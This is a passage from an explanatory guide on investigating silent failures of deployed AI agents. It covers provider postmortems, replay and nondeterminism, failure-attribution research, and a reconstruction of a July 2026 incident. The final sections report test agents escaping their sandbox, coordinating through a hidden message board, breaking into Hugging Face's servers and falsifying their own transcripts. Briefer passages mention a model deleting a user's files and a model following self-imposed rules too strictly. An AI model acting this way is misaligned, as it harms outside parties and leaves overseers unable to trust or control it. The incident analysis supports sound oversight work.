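Teams can compute output statistics without knowing the correct answer to each request. A sudden increase in the average refund could reveal that a new line in the system prompt had made the lamp shop's agent refund whole orders, though a single $480 mistake would barely change the average. Strange shifts can also appear in a model's wording. According to WaveSpeed (2026), OpenAI published a postmortem in April 2026 on GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins, trolls and pigeons. Other statistics describe how an agent works. Bruno (2026), in *Zdá se vám, že "zhloupl" váš chatbot?*, a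 Czech social-media post, reported that Claude used to read nearly seven related files before each code fix and now reads at most two. The post gives no method, but any team that saves its tool calls can compute the same number. A fall like this would be a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't prove that the code had become worse.

### Checks on real-world effects

A rule applied to payment records can catch some failures with near certainty. In the blender case, the shop knows the purchase and refund dates, so a nightly query could list every refund made after the 30-day limit without a grader. The lamp refund is harder to catch because $480 is the right amount if all ten lamps broke. To detect that mistake, the shop would have to compare the payment with the customer's message.

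A similar check can catch things that should have happened but didn't. Wu wrote a new daily job that passed its tests and reached the live system but never ran, because nobody had added it to the schedule. His system now compares the jobs that should exist with the jobs the computer is set to run.

The check must also distinguish finding nothing from having no access. In Wu's longest silent failure, a backup failed for 60 days because the operating system was blocking it. The operating system also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty output that the software recorded as normal.

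Most automated checks guard against failures that someone has already imagined. Wu reviewed 15 of his incidents and found that the checks in place beforehand could not have fully caught any of them, while those he added afterwards would largely block a repeat of 13. He therefore spends half an hour a week reading what his system sends its user, and he says this still finds more than the automated checks do. This is one person's experience with one system, but the habit takes little enough time that others could copy it.

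### Anthropic's three faults of 2025

The faults that degraded Claude in August and September 2025 got past Anthropic's tests for weeks. Anthropic describes three, which overlapped:

| Fault | Start | Extent | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for very long contexts | 5 August | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first; 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August | Fix released from 4 September; complete on all platforms by 18 September |
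| Misconfigured servers gave high probability to tokens that should have been rare | 25 August | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August; Sonnet 4 until 2 September | Rolled back on 2 September |
| A compiler bug sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration | 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both) | Haiku 3.5; possibly some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests | Rolled back on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3; later also for Sonnet 4 as a precaution |

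A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made the routing fault worse by sending more short requests to the wrong servers. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in this period had at least one message misrouted. That share is much higher than the share of requests misrouted because each user sends many requests. Routing was also "sticky": once a request had gone to a wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too, so some users had repeated problems while others saw nothing unusual. Misrouting was less common for customers who reached Claude through other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google Cloud.

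The compiler bug had been present for longer. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes went missing and wrote a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second, deeper bug.

Before each release, Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, made spot checks and tried the change on a small group of users. These tests did not show the decline that users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If a stray token causes an error in some code and the model then corrects it, the benchmark still records a pass. Anthropic also admitted relying too much on noisy evaluations.

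The complaints were confusing because each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the company had no clear way to match them to recent changes, and it did not immediately suspect the load balancing change made that day.

Anthropic's privacy controls limit when staff can see users' conversations with Claude, especially conversations that users haven't submitted as feedback. These limits protected users, but they also kept engineers from seeing the examples they needed to reproduce the faults.

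Anthropic at first reported a real fault but left out another. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quoted an early statement in which the company attributed a 56.5-hour decline in Opus 4.1, ending on 28 August, to an upgrade of its serving software. The routing error had already been active for three weeks and was about to get much worse. As late as 12 September, Anthropic added Opus 3 to the list of affected models, ten minutes before announcing that it saw no ongoing issues (*Model output quality*, 2025).

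Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality tests on its live systems, and better tools for investigating feedback without weakening privacy. It also added a test for unexpected characters, because one fault had put Thai and Chinese text into English answers.

### Later investigations by providers

OpenAI's Codex investigation of October 2025 also began with complaints that the company's product metrics did not support. Tibo reports several smaller faults rather than a single large one. The team found that some older hardware performed slightly worse and removed it. Quality also fell each time Codex summarised a long conversation to free up space. In under 0.25% of sessions, a bug in how the software restricted the model's choice of tokens made some answers switch language mid-sentence. To reduce the number of possible causes, the team removed more than 60 feature flags,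 which turn parts of the software on or off for particular users.

In April 2026, Anthropic published its account of the three Claude Code changes described earlier. It had released them on 4 March, 26 March and 16 April, and had reversed or fixed them all by 20 April. This time Anthropic could immediately rule out its API and model servers as the cause, but once again neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problem at first.

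The bug that deleted earlier reasoning passed human and AI code reviews and several kinds of automated test. A test lasting a few minutes never includes the long pause that triggers the bug. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company, and engineers needed over a week to confirm the cause. The prompt line that shortened replies had gone through several weeks of testing without a visible decline. Anthropic then ran a broader set of evaluations, removing one prompt line at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop.

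Anthropic responded by having more staff use the exact public version, running a broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt, and releasing risky changes more gradually. It had promised continuous testing seven months earlier, but it still credited users who had sent feedback or posted reproducible examples with making the diagnosis possible.

Other accounts from 2026 give less detail. AI Scroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* reports that OpenAI fixed two faults that had degraded GPT-5.5 in Codex in May but published no formal postmortem, so customers could not tell whether the faults lay in a prompt, routing or servers. In July, users reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that this happened mostly when users had given Codex full access without a sandbox (a restricted area for running commands). The model tried to redefine the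 variable that points to the user's home directory, then deleted the directory by mistake. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026) adds that OpenAI promised a detailed postmortem and planned to steer users towards safer permission settings.

A provider may also deliberately change answers without telling the user. *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that in the first two days of Fable 5, in June 2026, Anthropic applied hidden restrictions to requests about building advanced language models, affecting about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic later called the secrecy a mistake, and blocked requests now produce a visible message. When users complained in November that Claude was leaving tasks unfinished, some suspected sabotage. Anthropic denied it, suggested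 that the model was following self-imposed rules too strictly, and asked for session identifiers to trace individual cases. A deployer who sees only a poor answer cannot tell which of these explanations is correct.

### What studies of cloud incidents found

Two studies from Microsoft give a wider view. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, compared the company's generative AI incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 with those in its other cloud services:

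| | Generative AI services | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| Incidents that monitors reported | 61.7% | 86.3% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Distinct monitors per 100 monitor-reported incidents | 25.9 | 74.4 |

The immaturity of the AI services and their monitors explains part of the difference, since 45.9% of the services were still in development or preview and many monitors were adapted from tools for other services. But some failures are also harder for monitors to detect. Among the serious AI incidents that the researchers examined closely, 14.5% involved invalid output, where the service returned a result without an error but the content was poor or a content filter had malfunctioned. Users often had to report these failures.

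*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examines 156 severe incidents from April to June 2025 on a Microsoft platform that runs AI models. Monitors caught 115 (74%) before customers reported anything. The two studies' samples are too different to show whether detection has improved. All 156 incidents had an HTTP error code, so the study covers almost only failures that raise an error, and monitors still missed a quarter of them. Neither study includes silent failures that nobody reported.

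### What to do at the first alarm

Repairs can destroy the evidence of what went wrong. Chen and colleagues found that engineers ended 22.4% of the serious AI incidents they studied with improvised fixes and 15.2% by returning to an earlier version. Another 19.7% cleared up without intervention. In all these cases, the faulty state may be gone before anyone has explained it.

If the agent is still causing harm, the deployer should stop that first, in the least destructive way available. The lamp shop could switch off the refund tool and leave the rest of the system running. It should then preserve the evidence before changing anything else:

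1. Suspend automatic deletion of traces, stored prompts and tool logs, from well before the first known failure. Ask the model provider and the owners of any tools to do the same, and give them the response and trace identifiers.
2. Copy the full traces of the reported runs, including the text, retrieved documents and memory, to storage that the agent cannot write to. Raise the sampling rate to 100%, and save some successful runs for comparison.
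3. Record the versions of the model, system prompt, scaffold and tools, together with every setting and feature flag.
4. Only then patch or roll back, and note the exact time, so that investigators can compare runs before and after.

Wu requires a full causal analysis before any fix. That rule suits a personal assistant, but a shop that needs its refund system back can reasonably preserve the records and then patch the system.

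Wu's 60-day backup failure shows why patience can help, though. He considered six explanations, including the disk's format, wrong ownership settings and a disconnected drive, and ruled out each one with data. Every time, he collected another kind of evidence instead of changing the code on a guess. The operating system's audit log finally showed that a privacy control had been denying the backup job access to the disk.

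## Repeating a run and locating the step at fault

In the lamp case, two explanations remain for the $480 refund: a misreading, or the new line in the system prompt, "Refund damaged orders in full." Rerunning the step with and without that line may show which is correct, but this takes more preparation than rerunning an ordinary program.

### What to save

Repeating a single model call requires only what went into that call. For the agent to continue afterwards, the investigator also has to recreate the systems around it.

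| What to save | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | A newer version may choose differently |
| Settings, such as temperature, random seed and amount of reasoning | The model may reason for longer, or less, than it did in the original run |
| Full context, in its original order | The model may never see the sentence that misled it |
| Scaffold code and tool descriptions | The model may have different options, or the scaffold may handle its reply differently |
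| Every tool result | The order look-up may return today's price |
| The documents the agent could search | A repeated search may find a newer refund policy |
| State of outside systems | The order may already show a $480 refund, so the agent pays nothing |

Recorded tool results cover only the calls made in the original run. If the agent looks up a different order during the repeat, no recorded result exists. The investigator then needs a working copy of the order system, with the data it held on the day of the original run. The copy also needs a stand-in for the payment service, or every repeat will send the customer more money.

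A saved state can seem complete but omit something needed to repeat a run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, took snapshots of a simulated environment whose tools fail at random. They replayed a fixed procedure from 24 of these snapshots, with no model involved. Five copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had omitted the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. When the researchers saved that position too, all 24 matched the original run.

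A team would have approved the faulty snapshots if it had compared the copies only with each other, or had checked only the final result, which was the same every time. The investigator should therefore start by replaying the run unchanged and comparing it with the original step by step.

### Why identical requests get different answers

Identical requests often get different answers even at temperature zero. At that setting, the software always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one at random, so the answers should match.

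Differences between runs start with rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. If a program adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0, because 0.1 is too small to register beside such a large number. If it subtracts first, it gets 0.1. A model computes a vast number of sums, and the server handles several customers' requests together in a batch whose size affects the order in which the chip adds the numbers. One customer's answer therefore depends slightly on how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost equally probable, rounding can decide between them, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that choice.

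Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, measured the effect. The lab sent one request to an open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". In a tool call, a different token could change the amount of a refund. The lab then replaced the operations responsible with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers matched. In a separate speed test, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with these versions and 26 seconds without them.

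vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running open models, have since adopted the method. According to *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needs a repeatable answer can cut the speed of its whole batch by 56%, which may be why teams use the method mainly for debugging and verification. *CoRun* (2026) describes an approach that causes less slowdown. Most ordinary operations give a token the same result anywhere in a batch of a given shape, so the system schedules and pads its batches to take advantage of this.

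A bigger problem for an investigator than a slow server is that the original run probably took place without any of these methods. A team could get the same answer 1,000 times in repeatable mode and still not get the one the customer received. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the chips can change the answers, and that in reasoning models an early rounding difference can grow into a different chain of thought. Pakhomov and Nijkamp write that exact replay may be unavailable for provider-hosted models, which most deployers use.

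### Playing back recorded outputs

An investigator examining the scaffold can avoid the model's variation by using playback, which runs the scaffold again with the saved model replies and tool results instead of calling the model or the tools. If a saved reply contains a request for $48.0 and the scaffold sends a request for $480, the scaffold has a parsing error.

Playback takes little compute and transfers no money. If the scaffold itself contains no randomness, playback gives the same result every time, so one repeat may be enough. If the scaffold makes a request that isn't in the recording, playback should stop, because the code or the record must differ from the original.

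Timing faults are harder to reproduce by playback. Pandey and Singh's gateway lost conversation turns only when two processes overlapped, so playing back either one alone would not reproduce the loss. Playback also can't show why the model asked for $480, because the model's replies are fixed in advance.

### How many repeats are enough

Once the model is running again, the investigator has to repeat the task and count how often it fails. The chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* independent repeats is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the failure rate. If the task fails in 2% of runs, it takes 149 repeats to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. An engineer who reruns the task once has a 98% chance of seeing nothing wrong, even if the fault is still there.

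The same formula shows which failure rates *n* clean repeats can rule out. At 95% confidence, they rule out any rate above the solution of (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which is roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large.

| Clean repeats, with no failures | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 149 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

One clean repeat is therefore almost no evidence that a fault has been fixed. If the fault occurred in 2% of runs, a deployer needs about 149 clean runs to support a claim that it is fixed, which can take a lot of time and compute when an agent works for hours. Resuming from a late step takes less of both than starting again, provided the saved state is good.

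The repeats also have to be independent. Anthropic's routing fault of 2025 was "sticky", so 149 repeats in one conversation might have tested only one server. Repeating the run today would not reproduce that fault, because Anthropic has repaired it.

### Changing one thing

To test a cause, the investigator resumes the run from a chosen step with one thing changed. For the lamp refund, the procedure would be:

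1. Restore copies of the order and payment records as they stood just before the refund.
2. Take the saved context of the model call that requested $480.
3. Send it to the same model version 20 times without changes, and record the refund requested each time.
4. Remove only the line "Refund damaged orders in full", and send the context another 20 times.

Suppose the results, which are invented here, were as follows:

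| Context | Asked for $480 | Asked for $48 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 17 | 3 |
| Without the new line | 1 | 19 |

If the line made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a million tries. The shop could conclude that the line contributed to the mistake. The single $480 request without the line suggests that the model occasionally makes the mistake anyway.

If each version had asked for $480 in 17 runs, the new line would be an unlikely cause, and a misreading would be more plausible. If neither had produced the error, the test would have been inconclusive, because the failure might still occur in up to 14% of runs, or the saved context might lack whatever caused it. Rare failures need far larger tests. If the unchanged context failed 2% of the time, the shop would need about 300 repeats of each version to expect six failures with the unchanged context and none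 with the other. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 3% of the time.

The unchanged repeats are essential because agents often recover without any correction. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, simulated a retailer's back office and collected 62 runs in which an agent had failed consistently. They resumed each run from a randomly chosen step with the agent's original action, and 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. An investigator testing a useless correction could have wrongly attributed those successes to it.

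Deleting a line also shortens the prompt. Pakhomov and Nijkamp list a control for this, replacing the line with harmless text of the same length. They also describe tests that keep the words and change only their apparent source. In an experiment they cite, models were 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to explicitly correct a false claim when the same words came from a user, a tool or memory rather than from their own reasoning. The lamp shop could test a suspicious sentence in the courier's email this way, by moving it into the customer's message and checking whether the refund changed.

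The investigator has to restart the run from a point before the payment. If the run resumes after the payment, with the text edited to say $48, the payment records will still show $480. The agent may then react to this contradiction, which was not present in the original run.

The investigator should also remove the suspected cause rather than add a remedy. Adding "Refund only the broken item" would probably bring the amount down to $48 whether the model had followed the new line or misread the order, so the result wouldn't show which happened. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that their scores have the same limit, because any correction that works earns credit even if it doesn't address the earliest cause.

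### The decisive step

The lamp run has only a few steps, but many runs have dozens, and the investigator has to decide which step to change. Researchers usually look for the decisive step, the earliest one whose correction would make the run succeed. For the lamp refund, this is the model call that produced the $480 request. The look-up before it returned the right price, and the agent wrote to the customer after the money had gone out.

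The decisive step shows where a run went wrong but not necessarily why. The new line in the system prompt isn't a step, so an investigator who stopped at the model's call would miss it.

Definitions of the decisive step also differ. Suppose a second agent had the job of checking refunds and let this one through. Correcting the first agent's call would still have prevented the failure, so that call is still the decisive step under the usual definition. Chen and colleagues instead look for the point where failure became inevitable. They treat a mistake as recoverable while a later component is responsible for catching it, so for them the decisive step would be the failed check. The shop may want to fix both, but a benchmark that accepts only one answer would mark the other wrong.

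A run can have several steps whose correction would help. In one of Canale and Soulis's examples, an agent handling compensation for late deliveries took 44 steps and failed because an email to the customer was missing or incomplete. They asked 13 models to choose one step and replace the agent's action there, then let the agent continue five times:

| Correction | Models that chose this step | Successes out of 5 | Successes with the original action |
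|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a different email | 9 | 4 or 5 | 1 |
| Step 34: look up an order first | 3 | 1 or 3, depending on the order | 0 |
| Step 42: refund a different amount | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Looking up the right order at step 34 made success possible, and rewriting the email at step 43 made it nearly certain. The definition of the step at fault assumes that a correction either works or doesn't. When the agent's later choices vary between runs, someone has to decide how often a correction must succeed before the corrected step counts as the one at fault.

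Other failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, examined 596 failures by a small model that served simulated airline and shop customers. They used replay to look for the first change to the records that made the correct result unreachable, and found one in only 66 failures (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a person while it could still have finished the task. The share of failures with such a change varied by agent and task, from none of one model's failures on airline tasks to 87% of another's in telecoms support.

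The fault may also lie outside the agent. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) excluded 12 of 100 failed runs because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure. The lamp refund would belong in that group if the order look-up had returned $480 as the price of one lamp and the agent had handled the reply properly.

A run can also contain two mistakes that would each make it fail on their own. If an agent pays two wrong refunds, correcting only one still leaves a failed run, so neither step meets the definition. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) handles such cases with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit. It averages what each correction adds over every possible order of corrections. In the refund example, the second correction always completes the repair, and each step comes second in half the orders, so each gets half the blame. This is a sensible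 way to share responsibility, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that the method has so far been validated only on two synthetic models of cause and effect.

### How well models find the step

Reading long traces is slow, so researchers have tested whether language models can do it. They usually start with Who&When, a 2025 collection of 184 failed runs by groups of agents, in which people labelled the decisive step in each run. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) reports an average length of 8.7 steps for the 126 runs by automatically assembled groups and 51.6 steps for the 58 runs by hand-built ones.

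*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) presents 148 traces in an OpenTelemetry-based format, in which experts marked 841 errors. A model had to give both the type and the location of each error, whether or not it was decisive. The best model scored 18% on research tasks and 5% on software repairs. Scores fell as traces got longer, and some traces were too long for several of the models to read.

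Later methods have done better:

| Test | Failed runs | What counts as correct | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically assembled groups | 126 | The labelled step | 25.5% in the original tests; 52% by 2026 |
| Who&When, hand-built groups | 58 | The labelled step | 8.8% in the original tests; 28% by 2026 |
| Chen and colleagues | 220 | The step agreed by experts | 33.3%, with the chance to rerun the system |
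| Canale and Soulis | 62 | The corrected run succeeds more often than the unchanged one | 51.3 percentage points more often |

The Who&When scores are as cited by Naagarajan and Streif. Training a model specifically for the task can improve them. The *AgenTracer* project made training examples by replaying runs and injecting faults, and its small model beat much larger general-purpose models on Who&When by up to 18%.

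The result from Canale and Soulis is the most useful for an investigator, because it depends on what happened after the correction rather than on a label. xAI's Grok 4.7 scored highest, at 51.3 points, but the differences between the 13 models were too small to rank them reliably, and the Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting. In 5 of the 62 runs, no model repaired the failure. The test also favours replay, because its simulated back office behaves the same way every time and Canale and Soulis kept only failures that recurred when the agent tried again. The scores are therefore weak evidence about a failure that occurs in 2% of runs on live systems.

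### Why the agent is easier to find than the step

When several agents work together, models identify the agent at fault much more often than the step at fault. In Chen and colleagues' full traces, the AI agent found 30% of the decisive steps and named the right component in 65.9% of runs. When it could rerun the system, its accuracy rose by three percentage points for steps and by less than one for components.

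The step at fault is harder to identify than the agent partly because there are more steps to choose from. In a run with four agents and 52 steps, a random guess has a one-in-four chance of naming the right agent and a one-in-52 chance of naming the right step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an answer can name the right agent but the wrong step, because one agent may act many times in a run.

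Finding the agent at fault and finding the step also depend on different evidence. An agent's role often shows which part of the work it was responsible for, but finding the step requires knowing what the agent had read at each point. Removing the inputs from the traces reduced the accuracy of Chen and colleagues' AI agent by about a third on steps, but only about a sixth on agents. Finding the agent is easier, but it is of little use to the lamp shop, which has only one refund agent.

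### When the labels are in dispute

A low score may mean that either the model or the label was wrong. In their first round of labelling, Chen and colleagues' experts agreed less about the step at fault (0.64) than about the agent at fault (0.72), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The experts settled the uncertain cases by discussion.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim et al., 2026) instead keeps the disagreements between experts. Three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to failure in 289 runs. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the steps that anyone marked, and 56.1% were marked by only one expert. The experts often disagreed about how the agents should have approached the task. For example, one might expect them to search the web first, while another would accept an attempt to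 write code.

In and colleagues then asked models for several answers and compared the models' rankings of steps with the experts'. On the longer runs, the best model scored 0.44 out of 1, against 0.13 for random guesses. They conclude that models looked weak on earlier benchmarks because those benchmarks allowed only one answer. They are partly right, because a single label rejects some reasonable answers. But matching the experts' opinions doesn't show that any of the marked steps caused the failure, and nobody reran the systems to check.

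Labels can also make a method look better than it is. When replay found no decisive step, Naagarajan and Streif labeled the point where the agent gave up, which is usually at the end. On three of their sets of runs, a rule that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, but it did little better than chance on failures with a step that replay could confirm. They recommend reporting how far a method beats the best fixed rule of this kind. By that standard, the 52% on Who&When is a real improvement, because always naming the first step scores only 16%.

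Researchers can avoid disputed labels by creating the failures themselves. For *Who&When Pro*, they replayed successful runs up to a chosen step, injected one error and let each run continue. *ReCast* (2026) explains that they kept a run only if the error made it fail, which left 12,326 runs with a known cause. Injected errors may not resemble the ones agents make on their own. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also found no measurement of how closely the replays matched the original runs.

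An investigator trying to explain one failure can't rely on a single answer from a model. When Canale and Soulis asked GPT-6 Luna about the same 62 runs twice, it chose the same step in 74% of them. Results improved when In and colleagues combined models from different companies. Agreement between models also helps an investigator decide which step to replay first. In Canale and Soulis's tests, corrections at the step that most other models chose raised the success rate by 48.1 points on average, compared with 30.5 points for corrections elsewhere.

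## Reconstructing the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's servers while taking an internal test. The agents were not part of any product, but the case is useful to people who investigate deployed systems because its reconstruction is unusually well documented. Both companies published detailed accounts, and OpenAI let outside researchers read the agents' transcripts.

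In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must attack a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure its models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but agents could install software from an internal store that ran on a program called Artifactory. Some agents began leaving messages for each other in this store. They used previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet, then entered Hugging Face's systems through exposed credentials and more such flaws.

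METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. In a technical report published the same day, 26 August, OpenAI adds that the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories.

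### How the companies recognised the incident

| Date | What someone noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The tests and training continued |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged a scan of OpenAI's research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents; on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
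| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after the software store had failed | Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the store, and rebuilt it; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by an AI agent system | Nobody yet knew whose agents they were |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity around Artifactory | OpenAI began stopping the test five and a half hours later |
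| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere | The two companies matched the credentials |

The responders of 27 June had already found a message board and knew that agents were using Artifactory to reach other parts of the network. But according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the alert of 5 July did not realise that the board existed or what the messages meant. The company doesn't explain why the earlier finding didn't reach them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that some early signs should have led to an earlier response, and says the company is still reviewing how its staff handled them.

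OpenAI preserved evidence on 5 July by taking the store offline and saving its contents before setting up a new one. The new store contained no messages, but agents built another board there within a day of the tests restarting.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in while it was still going on and cut the agents off on 13 July. OpenAI's next alert came six days later and concerned agents breaking into OpenAI's own systems. If the agents had stopped after Hugging Face locked them out, OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover its part in the attack.

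### What each company could see alone

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

| Company | Evidence it held | What it could not tell from that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Logs from its own servers; some of the agents' logs; a list of stolen credentials | Which model was involved, what task it had and what it had written in its reasoning |
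| OpenAI | Security alerts; the message board; transcripts with the agents' reasoning | What the agents had done inside Hugging Face, and that the two investigations concerned the same event |

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that agents had saved in a user's account at another company, which OpenAI does not name. They warned Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. It also reported that it had found the same storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory store during its investigation.

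The credentials linked the two companies' records, much as a trace identifier links the records of two programs. The hostname might have linked them sooner, but OpenAI's account doesn't give the date when Hugging Face first noticed it.

### Hugging Face's reconstruction

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a first analysis of more than 17,000 recorded events. The company used language models to put the events in order and list the credentials involved, which took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the logs for containing real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises other companies to have such a model tested and ready before an incident.

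Hugging Face published a fuller technical timeline on 27 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the timeline's summary, in which Hugging Face reports recovering about 17,600 actions and grouping them into about 6,280 clusters. The actions ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, and 7,677 of them, or 44%, occurred on 11 July, according to noze's daily totals.

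The agents had been working from a sandbox that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to the internet. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from this sandbox. It then matched the actions in them with logs from its own servers. The matching logs are good evidence for the actions that appear in both, because two separate systems recorded them. The logs provide little evidence of what happened inside OpenAI's network, and the agents may have taken more than the 17,600 actions Hugging Face recovered.

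The evidence about motive was weaker. The only customer content the agents had opened was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or CyberGym, a similar test. Hugging Face said it inferred from this that the agents were trying to steal the answers.

OpenAI was slower to give details. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that the company had promised a technical report but had not said when it would release it. Four days later, Willison was still waiting for OpenAI to explain how its agents had got out (*Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, 2026).

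### How METR and Redwood got a fuller set of transcripts

On 29 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was working with METR and Redwood on a separate assessment of the models' behaviour, and with the security company CrowdStrike on the intrusion itself. Two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had planned a single visit of two days, but the first transcripts turned out to be a poor sample:

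| Visit | Transcripts available | State of the inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 285 | The full contents of the message board arrived late on the last day |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 | Checks suggested that most of the relevant activity was missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 in total | The team could trace nearly every message to an agent |

OpenAI chose the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion. To check how much of the agents' activity these covered, METR took a random sample of messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the sampled messages concerned Hugging Face, and METR found the writers of only three. OpenAI later found the writers of six. It then repeated the check on about 300 messages and found the writers of 25%. Allowing for writers the search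 had missed, OpenAI estimated that the 285 transcripts held roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

For the final set, OpenAI instead searched the ExploitGym runs of 7 to 13 July for the address of the message board. This rule was better because it did not depend on existing beliefs about the attack. The larger set also changed the findings, as the team learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts.

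The contents of the board were a second large source. The store held about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million began with the letters the agents used to mark their messages. Most of these were fragments of files. After reassembling the fragments, the team had more than 70,000 messages and files.

### Testing whether the record was complete

On the third visit, the investigators tested the new set in the same way. They drew 100 messages at random and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more, it found an agent that had probably written the message, but not the action. It could not trace the last one. (METR's breakdown of the six adds up to seven, perhaps because it counts one message twice.)

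METR concludes that the agents in its set wrote well over 95% of the messages, and that the transcripts show a little over 90% of the messages being written. A sample of 100 messages barely supports the first figure, because one was untraced and agents missing from the set could therefore have written up to 4.7% of all messages, at 95% confidence.

The test starts from messages on one board, so an agent that took part without posting there would not affect the result. Agents also communicated elsewhere, including in other parts of Artifactory and through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through Artifactory. METR found this plausible but did not check it carefully.

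### Estimating the missing times

The transcripts gave an approximate start and end time for each run, but no timestamps for the actions in between. OpenAI told the investigators it could not recover those timestamps with the time and computing power available. A standard trace would have included them.

METR estimated when messages were sent from the points where an agent received the current time, for example by checking the computer's date or getting a fresh reply from a website. The team assumed that messages between two such points were evenly spaced. If an agent saw 14:00 at message 100 and 14:30 at message 160, METR would estimate 14:10 for message 120. Many of these time readings existed only because the agents had accessed the internet without permission.

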